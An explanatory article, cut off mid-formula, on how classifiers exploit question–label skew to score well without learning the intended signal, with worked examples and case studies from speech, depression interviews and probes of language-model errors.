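# When a Classifier Learns the Question Instead of the Answer: Question–Label Confounds and Per-Question Balancing

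## Questions, responses and labels: the setting

A classifier is a program that learns to sort examples into categories from examples that people have already sorted. Researchers often build one from answers to a fixed list of questions. They may want to detect from a person's speech whether the speaker distrusts a machine, screen interview transcripts for depression, or predict which of a language model's answers are wrong. In each case the classifier should rely on the answer. But if some questions appear more often in one category than in the other, it can score well by recognizing the question, and its score is then little evidence that it can detect distrust, depression or error. One remedy is to discard training examples until every question has as many from one category as from the other. This is easy to do, but it leaves less training data and makes the classifier harder to test and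 to use elsewhere.

### A simple case

Suppose volunteers come to a laboratory and answer set questions aloud, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" and "How do you get to work?" They do this on one day after a normal night's sleep and on another after a night without sleep. A program has to tell from the recording of a single answer whether the speaker had slept.

Each recording is one example. Its *label* is the condition the classifier has to predict, sleepless or rested. Its *question identity* is the question the speaker was asked, whatever they said in reply. Software usually first reduces the recording to *features*, numbers such as syllables per second, total length of pauses and median pitch. Training adjusts the classifier's internal settings so that it predicts the right labels from the features of the *training data* as often as possible. A flexible enough program can do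 this by memorising, so the researchers hold back some labelled recordings as *test data* and judge the classifier on those. They often repeat this with a different portion held back each time, which is called cross-validation.

Most classifiers output a score. Here, the score is higher the more a recording resembles the sleepless ones, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a recording is labeled "sleepless". Accuracy, the share of recordings labeled correctly, depends on that threshold. It also depends on how common each label is. If there are 99 rested recordings for every sleepless one, a program that labels every recording "rested" is right 99% of the time.

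A measure called AUROC avoids both difficulties. The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of sleepless recordings caught against the share of rested recordings wrongly flagged, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area has a plainer meaning, which *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) derives from the distributions of the scores: it is the chance that a random positive example (here, a sleepless one) scores above a random negative one. With ties counting half,

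AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋),

where s₊ is the score of the positive example and s₋ that of the negative one. If three sleepless recordings score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three rested ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine pairs to compare. The sleepless recording comes out higher in seven of them, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Nothing in the definition requires the two recordings in a pair to answer the same question.

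### Confounds and shortcuts

A *confound* is a variable that is correlated with the label in the data but is not what the classifier is meant to detect. Suppose the laboratory put the question about getting to work mostly to sleepless volunteers. Describing a route takes longer than naming a city, and speakers pause more while they do it. A classifier that labels long, halting answers as sleepless will then often be right for a reason unrelated to sleep. Tired people may well also pause more, so the score alone is not enough to determine whether the classifier is detecting sleeplessness or the question.

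In causal inference, the related word "confounder" has the stricter meaning of a common cause of two variables. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, recommends reserving the word for that meaning but notes that many machine-learning papers use it for any misleading feature. The looser sense suits questions better because a question can be correlated with a label without sharing a cause with it, and sometimes the label causes the question to be asked.

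A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses a confound and works only while the confound keeps its link to the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many earlier failures caused by such rules under this name. One was a pneumonia detector that recognised which hospital an X-ray came from and relied on that hospital's pneumonia rate. A classifier can likewise recognise which question a response answers and rely on the share of sleepless speakers among that question's answers.

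Test data from the same collection cannot expose a shortcut, because the link it relies on holds there too. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) make this point in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* and measure what happens when the link breaks. They trained classifiers to recognise a target sound from clips in which a second sound always accompanied it, such as liquid with a woman speaking. They scored each classifier by averaging its accuracy on target clips and its accuracy on other clips, so guessing would score 0.5. For liquid, the score was 0.85 on test clips with the voice and 0.58 on clips without it. Birds with wind, cars with men's speech and applause with laughter showed smaller but statistically significant drops.

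Dogs with clocks showed no such effect (0.79 with the clock and 0.80 without). A confound in the data therefore makes a shortcut possible, but the classifier may not use it. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a classifier is more likely to use the shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the misleading ones. This is a concern for speech, because a few seconds of talk may contain only faint signs of the speaker's state but clear signs of the question.

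### How questions come to differ in their labels

Question identity becomes a confound when label proportions differ between questions. This difference, called *question–label skew*, can arise without anybody making a mistake.

Sometimes a study's design makes a question more common under one label than another. An experimenter may write two lists of questions, so that no volunteer hears the same question twice, and use one list more often on sleepless days. An experiment may also need certain questions in only one condition. In *Detecting Distrust Towards the Skills of a Virtual Assistant Using Speech*, Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2020) used 36 questions to study trust in a voice assistant, and six of them came up only with an assistant that participants had heard was poor. Random assignment can also leave the counts unequal. If a coin toss decides the condition each time, a question with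 20 answers will split 12 to 8, or more unevenly, about half the time. This chance skew will not recur in fresh data, but an unevenly assigned list will keep producing the same skew for as long as the laboratory uses it.

Language examinations have the same problem on a larger scale, because examiners set the topic and the topic tends to vary with the level. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, collected 6,049 texts by language learners from nine corpora, each graded on the European scale from A1 for beginners to C2. In one corpus, all the texts are English essays answering a single prompt, and about three-quarters are graded B2 or higher. In the Italian corpus, only 2 of 806 texts reach B2. A classifier that recognises the English prompt can therefore predict the grade fairly well without using any information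 about how well the learner writes.

The classifiers in that study were *probes*, small models trained on the internal activations of a larger language model. When the test texts came from the same mixture of corpora as the training texts, the probes' average agreement with the human grades was 0.587, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers held out a whole corpus for testing, average agreement fell to 0.379. The probes' lead over a crude baseline, which used only the lengths of texts, sentences and words, shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. It is unclear how much of the loss is due to topic, since the corpora also differ in language, type of task and method of grading.

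An interviewer who adapts to the person produces a different kind of skew. A clinician who hears something worrying asks more about it, so certain follow-up questions go mainly to people who are unwell. In *DAIC-WOZ* (2024), Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues found that in one widely used set of depression interviews, a "yes" to a question about an earlier diagnosis led to further questions that most other participants never heard. Any questionnaire with an instruction like "if yes, go to question 12" produces the same skew without human judgement, and in *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026), Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues saw follow-up questions diverge in the same way under a fully automatic interviewer. Unlike in the sleep experiment, the person's condition affects the answers, and the answers affect which question comes next, so the question is real evidence about the person.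 It is still a confound for a classifier meant to detect depression in how people talk, because the classifier can succeed by relying on the interviewer's reaction.

Skew is hardest to avoid when the label is whether the answer was correct, because hard questions get more wrong answers than easy ones, however carefully the researcher samples them. In the terms of *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, this correlation is world-induced, whereas one caused by a lopsided question list would be sampling-induced. This matters for programs that try to predict a language model's mistakes from its internal activations. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compares the danger to a teacher who predicts a wrong answer whenever the problem is hard, and who is often right without having looked at the student. Such predictions can be useful,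 but they cannot show that anything in the student's work, or in the model's activations, indicated the mistake.

### Class imbalance and speaker identity

Skew is easy to confuse with class imbalance, where one label is more common than the other in the whole dataset. Either can occur without the other, as two invented versions of the sleep experiment show.

| Version of the data | Route to work: sleepless / rested | Capital city: sleepless / rested | All answers: sleepless / rested |
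|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed by question, balanced overall | 80 / 20 | 20 / 80 | 100 / 100 |
| Imbalanced overall, no skew | 20 / 80 | 20 / 80 | 40 / 160 |

In the imbalanced version, one in five answers to each question is sleepless, so knowing the question doesn't help predict the label. In the skewed version, a program that labels every route answer sleepless and every capital answer rested is right 160 times out of 200. The usual fix for class imbalance is to discard examples of the more common label until the two labels have equal totals. This would not change the skewed data, because the totals are already equal.

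Choosing a good measure does not solve the problem of skew either. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated classifiers on sets of 10,000 examples and found that each classifier's typical AUROC stayed the same as the ratio of positives to negatives varied from 1:99 to 1:1. But AUROC is robust only to the overall ratio, not to skew that differs between questions. In the skewed version of the sleep data, about two-thirds of the pairs of one sleepless and one rested answer come from different questions, and in nearly all of those pairs the sleepless answer is the one about the route to work.

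Research on shortcuts in general makes the same distinction between balancing classes and balancing *groups*, where a group is typically one label combined with one value of the confound. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) compared the two by how well classifiers did on the group they handled worst. Balancing groups gave the best results, but balancing classes alone was a strong alternative for data without a record of the confound. Such records are often missing or hard to obtain, as *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) points out. Studies built on set questions usually have them, since the researchers normally know which question each response belongs to.

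Speaker recognition is the other problem that resembles question–label skew. Medical datasets often hold many recordings from each patient, and if a random split puts a patient's recordings in both the training and test data, a classifier can recognise the patient and predict the diagnosis it learned for them. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) showed that this can make a classifier look far more accurate than it is, and *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) named it *identity confounding*. When the 2019 study shuffled the diagnoses among 22 people, so that the labels no longer reflected who had Parkinson's disease, classifiers of voice recordings still reached AUROCs centred on 0.95.

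A *grouped split* prevents identity confounding by putting all of one person's recordings in either the training data or the test data. It doesn't prevent question confounding, because a new speaker answers the same questions as everybody else, so whatever the classifier learned about the route question from the training speakers applies to the new one too. For this reason, Pepino and colleagues still had to balance the questions, even though they tested every speaker with a model trained only on the other speakers.

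## How a classifier reads the label off the question

A classifier usually receives only the features of a response, not the question that prompted it. It can still exploit question–label skew, because each question leaves traces in the features of its answers. When the data is skewed, training favours using those traces because they reduce errors.

### Traces of the question in the features

In the distrust study, Pepino and colleagues showed participants questions on a screen to ask a voice assistant, so the questions largely determined what they said. Some questions were short, such as "Define the word bank". Others had two clear parts, and most speakers paused between them. The classifier's 16 features included syllable rates and the ratio of pauses to speech, so a two-part question would tend to raise the pause ratio whether or not the speaker trusted the assistant. Adjusting each feature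 for its typical value on the question being asked improved the predictions, which suggests that the wording had been affecting the features.

A classifier can identify the question more easily from a transcript. An answer that mentions Canberra, for example, is probably an answer to the question about Australia's capital. Identifying the question can be easier still for a probe trained on a language model's activations. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had produced any of its answer, so any difference between two examples came from their questions. Those activations may well contain a sign that the model lacks the relevant fact, but they always contain information about the question too.

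The classifier only has to separate questions that mostly have one label from questions that mostly have the other, without identifying the exact question. A single feature may be enough for that.

### Measuring the available shortcut

Take an invented set of 80 answers to five questions. The labels are H and L, which could stand for high and low trust.

| Question | H | L | Share of H (p_q) | Best guess | Correct guesses |
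|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 5 | 0.75 | H | 15 |
| B | 5 | 15 | 0.25 | L | 15 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | either | 10 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 0 | L | 10 |
| E | 10 | 0 | 1 | H | 10 |
| All | 40 | 40 | 0.50 | either | 60 |

The *question-only rule* ignores the response and guesses the label that is more frequent for the question. If P(q) is the share of all answers that belong to question q, and p_q is the share of those with label H, the rule's accuracy is

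Σ P(q) · max(p_q, 1 − p_q).

Here that is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Without the question, the best possible guess would be right half the time.

If the rule uses p_q as its score, it also ranks the answers by question, in the order E, A, C, B, D from highest to lowest. There are 40 × 40 = 1,600 pairs of one H answer and one L answer. The H answer scores higher in 1,225 of them and ties in 250, so the AUROC is 1,350/1,600, or about 0.84. All the ties are between answers to the same question, which share a score, so an AUROC computed only within questions would be exactly 0.5.

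A third measure is the *mutual information* between question and label, which is how much learning the question reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(Q;Y) = H(Y) − Σ P(q) · h(p_q), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy H(Y), whose H is unrelated to the label H, is the uncertainty about the label before the question is known. With 40 answers of each label, it is 1 bit. The function h gives the uncertainty that remains once the question is known, which is 0.81 bits for questions A and B, 1 bit for C, and 0 for D and E. The weighted average is 0.66 bits, so the question leaks about 0.34 bits of information about the label.

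A leak can show up in mutual information and AUROC but not in accuracy. Suppose one question has 12 H answers and 8 L answers, and another has 18 H and 2 L. The question-only rule guesses H for both questions and scores 75%, the same as guessing H for every answer. But the question still gives 0.09 bits of information about the label, and ranking answers by their question's share of H gives an AUROC of 0.70.

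These figures are ceilings on what the shortcut can achieve alone. If the responses in the five-question data held no other evidence about the label, no classifier could average more than 75% on fresh data with the same proportions. A classifier would come closer to that ceiling the more clearly its features reflected the question. If A and E were long questions, B and D short, and C in between, a classifier that used only the length of the recording could reach the full 75%, with an AUROC of 0.81. When the counts are small, the ceilings are uncertain and tend to be too high, because chance makes the labels somewhat uneven within most questions.

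### Why training exploits it

Using the question is the right thing to do if the only goal is to make few errors on data like the training data. Write r for whatever the response reveals apart from the question. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the label is H are

p_q / (1 − p_q) × P(r | H, q) / P(r | L, q).

The left-hand factor comes from the question and the right-hand one from the response. For question A, the odds start at 3 to 1 in favour of H. A response that is twice as common under L lowers them to 3 to 2, so H is still the better prediction. The response would have to favour L by more than 3 to 1 to change the prediction. For D and E, no response could change it, because all the training responses to each question have the same label.

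Reading the label off the question only raises a test score if the features reveal something about the question, the labels are skewed by question, and the test data have the same skew. Recognising question C perfectly would not help a classifier, since that question's labels are evenly split. The question-only rule would be right 50% of the time on new data in which every question had equal numbers of H and L, and 25% of the time if the proportions for every question were reversed.

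Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, state the last condition formally. They divide a classifier's input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part adds information about the target beyond the core part during training, but adds none once the classifier is in use. Their models predicted which of two search algorithms would do better on a numerical problem. They then stretched the problems' values in a way that changed some features but could not affect either algorithm. For a model that relied on the changed features, the share of variation explained fell from 0.85 on ordinary test data to 0.23 on the stretched problems. A model restricted to features that the stretching did not change explained 0.45 on both.

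### Balanced classes and new speakers

The classes here are already balanced, as in the skewed sleep data, so balancing them would change nothing. Holding out speakers would change very little. Suppose no speaker answered the same question twice, and we train on everyone except one person. Question A then has 14 H and 5 L answers, or 15 H and 4 L, or the same counts as before if that person didn't answer it. The more frequent label stays the same for A, B, D and E, so the rule still gets 50 of their 60 answers right.

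Test speakers still need to be kept out of the training data to prevent identity confounding. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) varied the overlap between training and test speakers while keeping the amount of training data constant. Depression detection accuracy dropped sharply on unfamiliar speakers.

A Japanese collection of emotional speech shows how much familiar wording can help a classifier even when the speakers are new. In it, 100 speakers each read the same 200 sentences, 50 for each of four emotions. The classes are balanced, but each sentence occurs with only one emotion. If we treat the sentence as the question, the leak is 2 bits, all the information in the four-way label, so a rule that used only the sentence would never be wrong. Atmaja and Sasou (2022), in *Effect of different splitting criteria on the performance of speech emotion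 recognition*, trained a neural network on acoustic features alone, without transcripts, and tested it on four kinds of split.

| Test speakers | Test sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 91.1% |
| New | Familiar | 87.9% |
| Familiar | New | 64.4% |
| New | New | 69.6% |

The network's accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points on new speakers and about 27 on new sentences. It still beat the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned something that carried over to other sentences. Oddly, it did worse on new sentences alone than on new sentences and new speakers together, even when every split had the same amount of training data. The choice of test sentences may explain this, because holding out 400 of the 20,000 recordings by sentence leaves only four sentences to test on, while the split by both criteria must have used at least 20. Retraining the network many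 times does not average out this effect, because the test recordings stayed the same.

Acoustic features do not always have this problem. IEMOCAP, a widely used set of acted conversations, has ten actors in five pairs, and different pairs perform the same scripts. *Learning Discriminative features using Center Loss and Reconstruction as Regularizer* (2019) left out the scripted conversations because their text correlates strongly with the emotion labels. Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2024), in *Fusion approaches for emotion recognition from speech using acoustic and text-based features*, kept them and compared ways of splitting the data. Their text classifier scored much better when only the speakers in the test data were new than when the scripts were new too. Their audio classifier did about equally well in both tests. One likely reason is that a script is easy to identify from a transcript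 but hard to identify from averaged pitch and loudness. The shortcut was stronger in the Japanese data, since each sentence determined the emotion and the network could learn from up to 100 readings of it.

### New questions with familiar properties

The natural next step is to hold out questions, so that no test question appears in the training data. The classifier then can't directly use what it memorised about E, but it may have learned something more general. In the version of the five-question data where A and E are long and B and D are short, length alone accounts for 0.26 of the 0.34 leaked bits. A classifier trained on this data would label the answers to a new long question as H. This would be no better than guessing if the association between length and label was an accident of those five questions, but it would work on the new questions too if whoever designed the study wrote longer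 questions for one condition.

Subject matter can have the same effect. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a much smaller model that processed only the question to predict whether the language model LLaMA-3-8B would answer factual questions correctly. On the ParaRel dataset, its AUROC was 0.83 when the test questions came from the same subject domains as the training questions, and 0.58 when the domains were new. The AUROC of a probe of LLaMA's own activations fell from 0.89 to 0.70. The form of a question also matters, because a yes-or-no question is easier to get right by luck. On another dataset, LLaMA answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly and 40% of those that asked for a number. The smaller model's AUROC of 0.58 on new ParaRel domains is still above the chance level of 0.5, which suggests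 that holding out domains did not remove every property of the questions that predicts the label.

The effect appears even without repeated questions, as in Kazei's set of 784. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62% of the questions about well-known facts, 33% of those about obscure facts, and 19% of those about facts that postdate the models' training data. Predicting success for the well-known facts and failure for the other two groups would be right 74.5% of the time, compared with 70% for always predicting failure. The probe of Qwen's activations did only 2.4 percentage points better than the best predictor based on features of the question, such as its year, domain, length and wording, and that difference was smaller than the variation in results between test portions.

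Difficulty is harder to hold out, because any new set of questions will also contain easy and hard ones. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had four language models attempt each problem 32 times and trained probes to predict which attempts would succeed. On unfamiliar problems from three benchmarks, the probes' average AUROCs were 0.68, 0.66 and 0.72. When the researchers compared only attempts at the same problem, the averages fell to 0.55, 0.51 and 0.52. So the probes had mostly learned which problems the models tended to solve. The one clear exception was a probe of a DeepSeek model on grade-school arithmetic, which fell only from 0.63 to 0.62.

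A similar problem occurs outside questionnaires. In one popular collection of real and fake news, each subject heading appears in only one class, like questions D and E, so the heading alone is enough to label every article. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, removed the headings, trained a classifier on some subjects and tested it on others. Its average precision, a measure of ranking with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.9995 to 0.9475. But all the real articles came from a single news agency, so those on new subjects still had that agency's house style. On a separately built collection of political claims, the AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.57. Those texts are much shorter, which may explain some of the loss, but much of the shortcut evidently remained in the test on new subjects.

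### When the question outweighs the response

The odds formula shows why a skewed question matters more when the true signal is weak. If the way people speak rarely favours one label by more than 2 to 1, a question whose labels are skewed 3 to 1 will nearly always decide the prediction. With a stronger signal, the same skew would change the prediction only in doubtful cases.

A flexible classifier can rely on the question even more than the formula warrants. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) explain why in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. A large enough model can fit all its training data by adopting a rule and memorising the exceptions, and they argue that training tends towards the rule with the fewest exceptions. In the five-question data, the question-only rule has 20 exceptions. A rule based on the speaker's voice would have 28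 if it were right 65% of the time, so training would favour the question. If it were right 80% of the time, it would have only 16, and training would favour the voice. This is a simplification, since a real classifier can combine the two.

Their simulations fit this account. They used 3,000 examples in which a clean shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time and the true signal was much noisier. The researchers gave the rarer groups extra weight in training and scored each model by its error rate on the group it handled worst. The best small model got 28.5% of that group wrong, while the largest models got about 55% wrong, even though their average error was lower. When all the groups were the same size, the large models did better than the small ones on the worst group too, so removing the skew also removes the reason to memorise the exceptions.

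How much a classifier relies on a feature depends on how easily it can use the feature, as well as on how reliably the feature predicts the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built data in which the true feature predicted the label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but made the shortcut 64 times larger in the input. Neural networks relied on the shortcut more than an ideal classifier would, and the excess was larger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of this bias. A linear model can still exploit question–label skew, because even an ideal classifier uses the question when it helps predict the label.

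Ordinary test scores can hide how much worse a flexible model does on new material. In Verma's news experiments, a pretrained neural network beat the linear classifier on familiar subjects but lost 12.9 points of average precision on new ones, compared with 5.2 for the linear classifier. In the emotion experiments by Pepino and colleagues, the choice between a small and a large text model depended on how the data were split, and the larger model's overfitting showed only when both speakers and scripts were new.

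Small datasets make this worse. A classifier can learn which label usually goes with a question from a few answers, but it may need many speakers to learn how distrust or depression affects speech, because the effect may differ from person to person. Verma's linear classifier reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.933 out of 1 with only 543 articles, even after headings, agency names and duplicates were removed.

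More data may not fix it. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a network early in training relies almost entirely on a misleading feature if that feature is much less noisy than the true one. This holds even if the classes are balanced and the true feature is the better predictor. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a label that depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither input is informative alone. They added a third input that nearly always matches the label, and proved that a small network learns this input first and that this suppresses learning of the real pattern, even with an amount of data that would be enough without the shortcut. The proof requires exceptions to the shortcut to become vanishingly rare, so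 it is most relevant to questions like D and E. They also found preliminary evidence that when exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, the network eventually learns the real pattern but keeps the shortcut too.

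## Measured cases: clinical interviews and language-model errors

When a dataset repeats a few questions, the question-only rule needs only a table of counts. When there are hundreds of prompts, or the questions never repeat, researchers instead train one classifier on the text of the questions and another on the responses, then compare their scores. They have done this for depression interviews and language-model errors.

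### Interviewer prompts and depression

The interviews researchers have used most come from DAIC-WOZ, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus. Participants talk to Ellie, an animated on-screen interviewer that a person controls from another room. Ellie has 191 prompts, ranging from general questions about sleep to "uh huh" and "that's great". The label comes from a questionnaire about symptoms of depression. It applies to the whole interview rather than to a single answer, so a classifier could use which prompts the interview contains as a shortcut.

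Burdisso and colleagues trained classifiers on 107 of these interviews (30 with depressed people) and evaluated them on another 35 (12 with depressed people). One type of classifier was a Longformer, a neural network that processes the words of a long text in context. The other was a graph convolutional network (GCN), which links each interview to the words that occur in it and ignores their order. The researchers trained each model once on the participant's words alone and once on Ellie's prompts alone. The scores below are F1 averaged over the depressed and non-depressed groups, so a program that labelled nobody depressed would score about 0.40.

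| Text given to the model | GCN | Longformer |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's words | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Ellie's prompts | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Ellie's prompts, first half of interview | – | 0.60 |
| Ellie's prompts, second half of interview | – | 0.84 |

Ellie used only 232 different words in the training interviews, while the participants used 5,858, yet both models scored better on Ellie's prompts than on the participants' words. The published scores imply that the GCN misclassified five of the 35 people from their own words and four from the prompts, while the Longformer misclassified nine and five. With the GCN, the prompts therefore led by only one interview. The evidence is stronger that the prompts were enough to classify most people correctly.

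The reason is that Ellie asks follow-up questions when people report an earlier diagnosis: how long ago it was, whether they still go to therapy and, if not, why they stopped. A classifier can infer the "yes" from these questions without ever receiving it. The diagnosis question is a weak clue to the label because Ellie may ask it of anyone. In one interview that Burdisso and colleagues examined closely, the prompt-based GCN relied on just four questions, all from this part of the conversation, and did not use the diagnosis question. Its evidence was clustered in the same way across the depressed group, usually after the halfway point, which fits the Longformer's scores on the two halves. The GCN trained on participants' words used evidence from the whole interview.

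Deleting Ellie's lines does not remove every trace of them, because people who have just been asked about therapy will probably talk about therapists. The participant-only Longformer did slightly better on the second half of the interviews (0.73) than on the first (0.67), though with 35 people such a small difference may be chance.

### The same test on three corpora

Watawana and colleagues repeated the comparison on DAIC-WOZ and two other collections, E-DAIC and ANDROIDS. E-DAIC extends DAIC-WOZ with interviews conducted by the fully automatic version of the interviewer. ANDROIDS contains interviews with 116 Italian speakers, 64 of whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression. Its interviewers were human and were told to say as little as possible.

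| Corpus | Longformer: participant | Longformer: interviewer | GCN: participant | GCN: interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| E-DAIC | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The ANDROIDS result is the most extreme and the hardest to explain. The prompts most useful to the GCN were about the person's family, work and past week, not about an earlier diagnosis. Interviewers may have prompted depressed people more often because those people said less, or phrased the same questions differently for them, but the researchers did not establish the cause. Transcription is another complication, because ANDROIDS has no manual transcripts and E-DAIC has them only for participants, so the researchers used software to transcribe both sides of both corpora. In one E-DAIC excerpt, the interviewer's lines include "Thanks for watching!",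 which is almost certainly a transcription error.

The Longformer's results on DAIC-WOZ also changed between the two studies. In 2024 it scored 0.84 from the prompts, 0.12 more than from the participants' words. In 2026 the same type of model scored 0.73 from the prompts on the same 35 interviews, only 0.02 more than from the participants' words.

All the scores in the table come from development data, which the researchers also used to choose the best configuration of each model. For DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC, they also tested these configurations on separate interviews, with mixed results. On the 47 DAIC-WOZ test interviews, the interviewer-only Longformer fell to 0.53, while the participant-only version scored 0.68. Their F1 scores for the depressed group alone were 0.27 and 0.54. The interviewer-only GCN still scored slightly higher than the participant-only version (0.62 against 0.59), but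 both scored 0.26 lower than on the development data. On E-DAIC, the interviewer-only Longformer scored 0.56 and the participant-only version 0.40.

Watawana and colleagues suggest that models that process meaning in context may sometimes be less prone to the shortcut than keyword-based models. The DAIC-WOZ result fits this suggestion, but the E-DAIC result does not, since the Longformer gained a good deal from the prompts there. The test sets have about 50 people, so these reversals may be mostly noise. The three corpora give good evidence that interviewers' prompts can reveal the label, but not that the prompts reliably reveal more than the participants' words do.

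### Prompts as context

Several research groups have deliberately given their models the prompts, reasonably arguing that an answer is hard to interpret without its question. For example, "not really" means something different after "do you have disturbing thoughts" than after "do you feel therapy is useful". A model given both sides of the conversation could use the prompts to interpret the answers and ignore the pattern of follow-ups.

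A higher score from a model given both the prompts and the answers is weak evidence that it uses the prompts as context, since the prompts would raise the score even if the model ignored the answers. Comparing it with a model given only the prompts is more informative. Burdisso and colleagues list five earlier text-based models that used both sides of the DAIC-WOZ interviews, with scores from 0.77 to 0.86. Their own GCN reached 0.88 from the prompts alone. Some models that also used sound or video scored higher, up to 0.96, but the gain can't be credited to context because those models had extra inputs.

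Burdisso and colleagues also combined their two versions of each model, labelling a person depressed only when both versions did. This raised the GCN's score to 0.90, but the combined Longformer scored 0.79, below its score from the prompts alone. Neither result directly tests the argument about context, because neither version processed a question together with its answer. These comparisons also don't settle whether a screening tool can legitimately use an interviewer's reactions, which depends on the tool's purpose.

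### Question-side shortcuts in predicting errors

Interview transcripts label each speaker, so researchers can delete one side, but a language model's activations have no similar labels separating information about the question from information about the model's ability to answer it.

Seo and colleagues tried to estimate how much of a probe's success comes from the question. Besides the effects of domain and question type, they describe a shortcut created by the answer key. One question in ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, is which field Daniel Bernoulli worked in. The key lists only "physics", although Bernoulli was also a mathematician, so a language model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. If questions about people's fields often have incomplete keys, a classifier can learn to predict failure whenever it recognises such a question, and this will stop working once the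 key is corrected.

Their measure, the *Approximate Question-side Effect* (AQE), is the test score of the question-only predictor whose ParaRel results appeared earlier. To build this predictor, they encoded each question with sBERT, a small model that summarises a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers, and trained a classifier to predict from those numbers whether the language model's answer was right.

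sBERT has 22.7 million parameters (adjustable internal values), while the language model LLaMA-3-8B has about 8 billion. Seo and colleagues assume that sBERT is large enough to capture a question's subject and format but too small to store many facts, and that the facts it does store have no connection with the ones LLaMA has learned. If so, whatever success the classifier has must come from the question.

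They computed the AQE for several datasets and compared it with two ways of predicting LLaMA's errors. One was a probe, a three-layer neural network trained on LLaMA's activations. The other was a confidence score, which they calculated by telling LLaMA to answer in one word and averaging the probabilities of its most likely first *tokens*, the words or word fragments a language model produces one at a time. They then made versions of the datasets with fewer shortcuts. All the figures are AUROCs.

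| Dataset | Version | AQE | Probe | One-word confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Original | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| ParaRel | New domains | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Mintaka | Original | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Mintaka | New domains, no yes-or-no or number questions | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| HotpotQA | Original | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| HotpotQA | No comparison questions | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
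| Explain | Original | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Explain | New domains | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

On the original datasets, sBERT's summary of the question alone reached an AUROC of about 0.7 or more. The probe did better on all of them, but its AUROC fell on every revised version. The confidence score's AUROC held steady or rose in most cases, and it slightly beat the probe on three of the four revised datasets. The exception was Explain, which asks for an open-ended account of a person, place or work, because one word is a poor guide to a long answer. The confidence score is a single number and can carry little information about a question's subject, so a classifier based on it has less of a shortcut to learn.

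Results were similar for a larger model, LLaMA-3-70B. On ParaRel, the AQE was 0.86 and the probe scored 0.90. On new domains, these fell to 0.53 and 0.69.

### Do the two contributions add up?

Seo and colleagues go on to subtract the AQE from the probe's score and treat the remainder as LLaMA's awareness of its own knowledge. This assumes that

A(question and model) ≈ A(question) + A(model),

where A is the AUROC a classifier reaches with the information in brackets. As written, the formula cannot be right, because a useless signal has an AUROC of 0.5 and two useless signals would add up to a perfect 1. Counting only the part above 0.5 avoids that problem, but their own results for ParaRel still contradict it. The AQE is 0.33 above chance. LLaMA's ordinary confidence, without the one-word instruction, is 0.21 above chance, and they regard confidence as mostly model-side. The sum would be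 an AUROC of 1.04, above the maximum. When they gave a classifier both the activations and the confidence scores, it reached 0.89.

Contributions can fail to add up because they overlap. But even entirely separate signals do not add on this scale, since there is less room for improvement near the top. Suppose two signals are independent once the label is known, and each has scores that follow bell curves of equal width. Let z be the point on the standard bell curve that has a share of the area equal to the AUROC to its left. The best combination of the two signals then satisfies

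z² = z_Q² + z_M²,

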